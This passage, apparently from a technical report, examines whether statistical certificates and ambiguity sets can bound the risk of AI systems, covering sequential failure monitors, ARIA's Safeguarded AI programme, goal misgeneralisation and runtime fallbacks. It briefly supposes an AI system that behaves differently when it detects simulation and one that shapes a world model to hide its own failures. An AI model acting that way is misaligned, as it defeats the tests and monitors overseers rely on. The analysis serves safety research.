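After deployment, the user can watch for a failure rate above the certified limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the user wants to detect a rise to 10%. If the user checks a fixed sample of 300 cases and raises an alarm at 22 or more failures, the chance of a false alarm at a 5% rate and the chance of missing a 10% rate are both about 5%.

A sequential test lets the user check for an alarm after every case. The user starts with the number 1, doubles it after each failure (0.10/0.05) and multiplies it by 0.947 after each pass (0.90/0.95). The test raises an alarm when the number reaches 100. If the failure rate is 5% or less, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. If the rate is 10% from the start, the average number of cases before the alarm is between 223 and 257.

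Those are only the cases whose outcome the user knows, and the controller may handle many more before the results arrive. Suppose the controller handles 100 cases a day, an engineer checks five of them, and each check takes 30 days to give a result. The 240 or so results arrive after about 78 days. By then the controller has handled about 7,800 cases and failed in about 780 of them, twice as many as the certificate allowed.

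*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a US e-commerce company that used a model to predict which customers would leave. The model performed much worse for customers acquired after a marketing campaign, but the company found this out only a few months later, when it could see who had left.

Smaller shifts take longer to detect. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints, dividing its error allowance among the tests. It detected a Y|X-shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If a probe means one request, only about 100 of the 2,000 had labels, and the shift would have added two or three errors to those.

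The sequential test is also slow to detect a shift that begins after a long good period. If the controller has a risk of 1% for its first 1,000 checked cases, the running number falls to about 10⁻²⁰, and it then takes more than 2,000 cases at a failure rate of 10% to bring it back to 1. The usual solution is to reset the number to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, so the user needs a higher alarm level. At a level of 10,000, false alarms come at least 10,000 checked cases apart on average, and the test detects a 10% failure rate within about 480 cases, or 96 days at five checks a day.

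When failures are rarer, more cases are required, but the number of failures among them hardly changes. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.2% takes at least 11,900 cases on average, including about 24 failures, compared with at least 22 failures in the earlier example. This kind of monitor is therefore of little use if a single failure is unacceptable.

Near misses can give an earlier warning. If the user can measure the parameters of each deployed environment, the simulator can run the inflated test on them without waiting for an outcome. The 1,375 passes on the inflated test certified that at most 1% of the cases from P fail it. If the share in deployment rises to 5%, the same kind of sequential test needs about 110 to 150 cases to detect the increase, possibly before the controller has failed. But this monitor relies on the simulator's results, so it cannot detect a mechanism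 that the simulator leaves out.

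## Whether an ambiguity set can contain the uncertainty about an AI world model

As an AI system can affect more things, it becomes harder to rule out that the world model is missing a mechanism. The world model for a warehouse robot has to predict shelves and motors, while one for a system that writes software, places orders and answers customers also has to predict people.

### Guaranteed safe AI

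In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and 14 co-authors proposed a research strategy called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

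A scenario certificate on sampled world models could act as a statistical verifier that gives a bound on risk instead of a proof. Both guarantees are relative to the world model, and an ambiguity set is one way to reduce that dependence.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, is funding work on this strategy with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The plan has changed a good deal. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he stopped the strand that was to train specialised models because he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the needed abilities soon anyway.

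His successor Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, revised the programme's thesis in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that strand into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity first. The programme ends in late 2027.

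ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any difficulty with world models. The change still matters here because a world model for a program mostly describes a machine that engineers designed and documented, while a supply-chain model has to predict customers and weather, which nobody designed. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains as part of its modelling.

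The proponents allow for more than one probability distribution. Ammann wants a modelling framework that can express both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a probability. Her goals include "imprecise" models, which work with sets of distributions. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the teams developing the theory include specialists in imprecise probability. But even with a language that can express a set of models, the user still has to work out how large the set must be.

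### Which model is right, and what every model omits

A user who samples world models does not know which of them, if any, is right, or whether they all leave out something that matters in reality.

Even the first fits awkwardly in a ball around P. If the same controller goes into hundreds of factories, Q is a distribution over factories and may resemble P. But an AI system that runs one national power grid acts in one environment, so Q puts all its weight on a single model and is usually far from P.

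In the two-delay example, P gives a delay of 10 ms in 90% of cases and 50 ms in the rest. Suppose there is only one site, and its delay is 10 ms, the more likely value. The total variation distance from P is then 0.1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.105 and the type-1 Wasserstein distance is 4 ms. All three exceed the controller's break-even radii, so the site lies outside the corresponding balls, although it lies inside the chi-square and density-ratio sets. If the delay is 50 ms, the Wasserstein distance is 36 ms, and the site lies outside every set.

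The user can avoid this by treating P, as in the first section, as the modeller's weights and Q as the weights of someone better informed. A total variation ball of radius 0.04 then means that this person would shift at most 4% of the weight. That may be a reasonable claim about expert judgement, but it does not limit how often the controller fails.

More data reduce the uncertainty about which of the considered models is best, but not the uncertainty about whether any of them is correct. As observations accumulate, a learner who considers only wrong models typically becomes confident in the least wrong of them, and the posterior distribution narrows just as it would around the truth.

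Unlike Kullback-Leibler and chi-square balls, Wasserstein and total variation balls can include distributions that generate models P never produces, but only if those models belong to the space of possible models. If a model is a list of friction, delay and load, a jammed sensor might appear as a very long delay. No combination of those three numbers describes an operator who learns to override the controller, so no ball over that space can cover that case, however large it is.

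A user can extend the space with one outcome, "none of the above", and count it as a failure. With 1,375 passes and a 5% target, the total variation certificate then holds if "none of the above" and all other differences from P together account for at most 4%. This is valid, but the only mathematical step it adds is subtracting the 4% from the 5% target, and the difficulty lies entirely in justifying the 4%.

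### Omitted variables

A world model that fits its data perfectly can still be wrong because it omits a variable. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, Taufiq (2024) studies how to evaluate a new decision rule with records of decisions made under an old one. He notes that if an unrecorded factor influenced both the decisions and the outcomes, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine the effect of an action.

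Suppose half of a hospital's patients were severely ill, which doctors could see but did not record. The doctors gave a drug to exactly these patients, and 60% of them recovered. Of the untreated patients, 90% recovered. An AI system now proposes to give everyone the drug. The records show that the treated half would contribute 30 percentage points to the overall recovery rate. They don't show how the other half would have responded to the drug, so the overall rate could be anywhere between 30% and 80%. Two world models could match the records exactly and still differ by 50 percentage points in the recovery rate they predict for the proposed policy.

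Taufiq derives bounds that hold for sequences of decisions, whatever the unrecorded factors are. He uses them to test digital twins, which are simulators meant to predict how a real system would respond to interventions. In the hospital example, we could use the records to refute a twin that predicted 85% recovery under the new policy, but not to confirm one that predicted 70%. A randomised trial could confirm the 70% prediction, because a coin flip would decide who gets the drug.

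This problem also affects the specification. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. Nobody observes both outcomes in the same case, so checking such a limit requires a causal model, and it may not be possible to identify one from a confounded record.

Every scenario used to evaluate an AI system is a test. If the system can distinguish simulation from deployment and acts differently in the two, its 1,375 passes give no information about how it will behave in deployment. Inflated tests don't solve this problem, because every model in the neighbourhood of a simulated case is also simulated.

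### Close models that differ on safety

Two world models can be a small distance apart and still differ greatly in safety. Suppose they differ only in the factor that multiplies a disturbance at every step, which is 0.99 in one model and 1.01 in the other. After 500 steps, the disturbance has shrunk to 0.7% of its original size in the first model and grown 145-fold in the second.

An inflated test with R = 0.02 around the first model would find the second, so the method works if the user knows that a matters and chooses a suitable scale for it. The method is less reliable for learned world models, which developers usually judge by average prediction error. Two such models can agree on all but one prediction in a million and still disagree about whether a safety interlock opens.

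One remedy is to define the distance so that two models are close only if every AI system under consideration has nearly the same probability of causing harm in both. A type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius r then adds at most r to the average probability of harm. But measuring how far the real environment is from the simulated ones requires knowing the probability of harm in the real environment, which the certificate was meant to establish.

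### Errors that build up over many steps

An AI system usually acts many times, and each step gives the world model another chance to be wrong. Suppose that in every state and for every action, the predicted distribution of the next state lies within total variation distance δ of the real one. A coupling can then keep the predicted and real states equal at each step with probability at least 1−δ, provided that they have been equal so far. After T steps the two histories still agree with probability at least (1−δ)^T, so the total variation distance between them is at most

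1 − (1−δ)^T.

No better general bound exists, because the distance equals this value when an event that the model excludes actually has probability δ at every step.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Kullback-Leibler divergences add up over the steps, so with an error of 0.001 per step, the controller's break-even radius of 0.041 covers about 40 steps. Covering 100 steps would require an average error of at most 0.00041 per step.

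To cover 10,000 steps at a radius of 0.04, δ must be at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶. In general, samples cannot establish this bound for total variation. Even in the easiest case, where the only possible error is one event that a sensor would recognise and that has the same probability at every step, ruling out a rate above 4 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 10⁻⁶ would take about 3.4 million independent real steps without the event.

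A planner that measures the real state every 40 steps and restarts its predictions from there does not carry old errors forward. Unmodelled events can still occur in every new window, so the total risk still grows with the length of the deployment. When the model is slightly wrong at every step, systems that damp disturbances accumulate less error, as the formula in the section on the radius showed.

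### When the AI system's actions change the distribution

An AI system influences which states it encounters, so each controller has its own Q. So far we have treated Q as outside the user's control.

Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis*, handle this for linear systems. The next state is Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, u is the control input and w is a random disturbance. The user has N recorded trajectories and estimates of A and B, with known limits on the errors in both. The method then goes as follows:

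1. For every recorded step, subtract the predicted next state from the observed one. The difference is an approximate sample of the disturbance.
2. For a candidate controller, feed these disturbances through the estimated model. The resulting trajectories form the predicted distribution, which is the centre of a Wasserstein ball.
3. Bound the distance between the predicted distribution and the real one under the same controller, and use it as the radius.
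4. Search for the controller that does best under the worst distribution in its own ball.

Both the centre and the radius depend on the controller, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose A and B are both estimated at 1, with errors of at most 0.01 and 0.05, and the controller applies u = −Kx. The predicted next state is then off by at most (0.01 + 0.05K)·|x|. The coefficient of |x| is 0.02 for a gentle controller with K = 0.2 and 0.055 for an aggressive one with K = 0.9. The aggressive controller keeps x closer to zero, which offsets part of the difference, but under the predicted dynamics the limit on the typical one-step error still rises from 0.033 to 0.055 standard deviations of the disturbance.

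The ball contains the actual distribution with a chosen confidence. This guarantee relies on the system being linear and on the limits for A and B, which Micheli and colleagues take as given. They note that the user could estimate the limits from the same data, but they would then hold only with some probability. Nobody has comparable limits for a learned model of customers or programmers.

Optimisation makes the problem worse because it favours actions whose results the model overestimates, which Micheli and colleagues call the optimizer's curse. If the predictions for 1,000 equally good plans each carry an independent Gaussian error, the best prediction is too optimistic by 3.2 standard deviations on average.

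The density-ratio set limits how much a planner's search can raise the risk, but a certificate for typical plans offers little protection when the planner chooses among many proposals. Suppose an AI system proposes plans at random, and at most 1% of the proposals are harmful plans that the world model wrongly passes as safe. If the system carries out the highest-scoring of n independent proposals, no kind of plan is more than n times as likely to be carried out as it is to appear in a single proposal. The chance of carrying out one of these harmful plans therefore stays within a 5% target for n up to 5. With 100 proposals, the chance that at least one is such a plan can be as high as 63%, and if the model's errors make these plans score highest, the system will carry one out whenever one is proposed.

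Training can produce a related failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which the trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. The two goals require different behaviour only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

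They prove that ordinary training allows this whenever the share of training mazes that separate the goals is no larger than the tolerance within which training finds the best policy. Suppose such mazes make up 0.5% of training and 90% of deployment, the tolerance is 1%, and pursuing the wrong goal in them can reduce reward by more than half of the maximum. Then some policy that counts as nearly optimal in training loses more than 45% of the maximum reward in deployment. A ball that contains this shift needs a total variation radius of 0.895 or a Kullback-Leibler radius of 4.4, far above the controller's break-even values.

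Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training a policy against an adversary that picks the mazes with the highest regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. If the policy's worst-case regret is within a given tolerance of the lowest possible, the policy is within the same tolerance of optimal under every distribution of mazes. The ambiguity set contains all distributions, so it needs no radius. In their grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods misgeneralised less than ordinary training but did not always find such a policy.

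The theorem covers only the mazes in a specified space, and it assumes a reliable reward signal in the rare ones. Even an ambiguity set with unlimited radius therefore covers changes in how often those mazes occur, but not mazes missing from the space. Still, if users can list the possible situations but have no idea how common each will be, they can train for the worst case instead of choosing a ball.

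### Where containment is plausible

Containment is still possible in some settings despite these difficulties. An envelope can cover the effect of an omitted variable even if nobody has identified that variable. Suppose a vehicle on a factory site always brakes at between 6 and 9 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs between 22 and 33 metres to stop. A controller that always leaves 33 metres is safe under worn tyres, heavy loads and any other condition, listed or not, that keeps braking within this range, though it leaves up to 11 metres unused. If ice reduces braking to 2 m/s², braking falls outside the envelope and the vehicle needs 100 metres to stop.

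This kind of conservative abstraction replaces a distribution with a range, so it doesn't rely on estimated frequencies, which could be wrong. It suits systems in which many causes act through a few measurable quantities. For a system that talks to people, nobody knows which few quantities would correspond to the braking rate.

Narrow domains also allow the matched-pair comparison between simulator and reality described earlier, because a company can measure hundreds of similar factories. In software, engineers can run a stronger test by attacking the system. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Withstanding attack is better evidence than an equally long period of normal operation, because an attacker searches for whatever the model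 left out. The HACMS evidence concerns a few components with precise specifications, and Ammann acknowledges that the effort required for proofs has grown steeply with system size.

A runtime fallback relaxes the requirement that the ambiguity set contain the uncertainty about the world model. Ammann describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for all three together. The monitor checks whether observations still fit the world model, and the backup takes over if they don't.

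Let c be the probability that, in a case outside the model, the monitor reacts in time and the backup prevents harm. Assume that the monitor never makes an ordinary case worse. The total variation bound then becomes

q ≤ p + r·(1−c).

With c = 90%, the break-even radius rises from 0.04 to 0.4, so up to 40% of cases could differ from anything P would produce. The weak point is c, because the user has to estimate it for cases nobody has anticipated. A backup also needs a safe state to return to, such as a stopped vehicle, and an AI system has no such state to return to after someone has read its message.

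### Credal sets, infra-Bayesianism and Bayesian bounds on harm

Some researchers drop the ball around a single P and represent ignorance in other ways.

A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, usually defined by what the user is willing to claim. For example, the user may say only that a sensor jams with a probability between 0 and 0.001 at each step. The user then reports that the probability of at least one jam over 100 steps is zero in the best case and 9.5% in the worst. Many of the balls in earlier sections are credal sets too, but this set is defined by a direct statement about jamming instead of a radius.

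Souradeep Dutta and colleagues build such ranges from data with imprecise neural networks. They train an ensemble of networks to predict how a simulated system behaves and treat the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. They aim for a guarantee that covers a large family of input distributions instead of one. The guarantee holds only if the true response lies within the range of the networks' predictions. The ensemble mainly captures uncertainty about which candidate network is right. Networks trained on the same simulator share its omissions, so their predictions can be close together and all be wrong about the real system.

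Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism allows partial hypotheses, such as "the delay never exceeds 60 ms, and anything else can happen", whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. A partial hypothesis corresponds to a set of environments, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over this set. If one of the agent's partial hypotheses is true, then under suitable conditions the agent learns to do about as well in the long run as that hypothesis guarantees.

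Partial hypotheses are the most direct answer to omitted mechanisms, because they can be true without describing those mechanisms. But at least one hypothesis must be both true and informative enough to guarantee safety. The hypothesis that anything can happen, for example, is always true but guarantees nothing. The learning results also assume that the agent can recover from early mistakes, so they are poorly suited to failures that must never happen even once. The computation is much harder than for a ball, since the agent has to plan against the worst environment in each set.

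Bengio and colleagues propose to block an action if any sufficiently plausible model of the world predicts that it will cause harm. A short argument shows which models count as plausible. Let θ* be the true model, and compare its weight before and after the data. If θ* is right, the ratio

prior weight of θ* / posterior weight of θ*

starts at 1, and its expected value never rises. By Ville's inequality, the ratio ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1−δ, therefore, the posterior weight of the true model always stays above δ times its prior weight. The guardrail looks for the highest predicted probability of harm among all models above this threshold, and that number bounds the true probability of harm.

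If the true model has a prior weight of at least 1/1,000 and δ is 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 10⁻⁹. Suppose a rival model starts with the same weight as the true one and predicts visible harm in 1% of trials, while the true model predicts none. After 2,062 harmless trials, the rival's weight is below the threshold and the guardrail can ignore it. Until then, the rival can cause the guardrail to block safe actions.

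The bound holds at all times simultaneously and remains valid when the AI system's actions influence the data, as long as the models describe the effects of those actions. This is an advantage over a ball with a fixed P. But if every candidate omits some mechanism, the true model has a prior weight of zero, the threshold is zero and the argument gives no protection. A very broad class of models makes an omission less likely, but it also spreads the prior thinly, which lowers the threshold and allows more far-fetched models to block an action.

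### Critics and proponents

Critics of formal guarantees mostly object to the world model, not the proofs. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs establish facts about symbols, not about the physical world, and that the AI threats people worry about most, such as engineered pathogens, involve systems too complex to model in the required detail. The difficulties above support much of his argument. If the error per step is 0.001 and cannot be made much smaller, a proof about 10,000 steps establishes almost nothing about reality.

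The proponents concede that the guarantee depends on the model. Ammann argues that verification at scale concentrates trust in the specification and the surrounding assumptions, which people can then audit carefully. She adds runtime monitoring as a second safeguard. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, she suggests checking consistency instead of correctness. In the interview with ARIA, Dalrymple stresses that a proof checker is harder to game than a finite set of tests because an AI system must cover all cases to satisfy it.

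These replies are convincing for software, where an auditor can compare the assumptions with documented hardware, but less so for open environments. An auditor who reads a world model can notice a wrong equation more easily than a missing one. A proof checker covers all cases in the model, but it can't check cases the model omits.

Whether an ambiguity set can contain the uncertainty also depends on who writes the world model. Ammann expects teams of people and AI systems to write world models, and lists the reliability of those AI systems as an open question. If one AI system helps write both the controller and the world model, the model may omit the cases in which the controller fails.

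Critics and proponents disagree partly because they compare a certificate with different things. Critics compare it with a guarantee about the real world, and it falls well short. Proponents compare it with the present practice of testing AI systems without stating any assumptions. Even an incomplete world model has value by that standard, because investigators can look up which assumption failed if a deployment goes wrong.

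### What evidence would justify a containment claim

Evidence that the ambiguity set contains the real distribution has to come from real environments, with the AI system in question taking the actions. Whole deployments are more informative than single steps because errors build up from one step to the next.

A user could run supervised pilots and count surprises, which are deployments that unfold in a way no distribution in the set allows. For a type-∞ ball or an envelope, a surprise is any real case farther from the simulated cases than the set permits. As with matched pairs, if 339 independent pilots produce no surprises, then surprises occur in at most 4% of deployments, at β = 10⁻⁶. With 74 pilots, the same 4% limit holds at 95% confidence. The user has to repeat the pilots after retraining the AI system, since the new system can bring about situations the old one avoided.

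For a 5% target, direct testing still takes fewer pilots and needs no world model. The world model is useful when the target is much stricter or when even one failure in a pilot is unacceptable. For a target of one in a million, direct testing would take about 13.8 million harmless pilots. Counting surprises cannot establish a rate that low either, so the evidence has to come from physical limits, such as the braking range, or from a fallback that works whatever the cause of the surprise.

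Users can also test how well their modelling handles omissions. They remove a known mechanism, such as jammed sensors, rebuild the ambiguity set without it, and check whether the set or the monitor still covers real cases of jamming. Repeating this for 20 known mechanisms and succeeding for 18, for example, gives a rough value for c in the fallback formula. The value is probably optimistic, because undiscovered mechanisms may be harder to detect than known ones.

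An independent team can provide another type of evidence by trying to break the system, and ARIA's 2026 funding call included a track for such adversarial evaluation. To estimate the effects of actions, the user needs experiments that assign the actions at random, because in records of past decisions an unrecorded factor may have influenced both the decision and the outcome.

A well-funded company could collect most of this for a factory controller, but independent trials of a general-purpose AI system are scarce because thousands of copies of the same model share the same flaws, act in the same economy and react to one another. An omission that affects one copy can affect all of them on the same day, so a thousand deployments may provide little more information than one.
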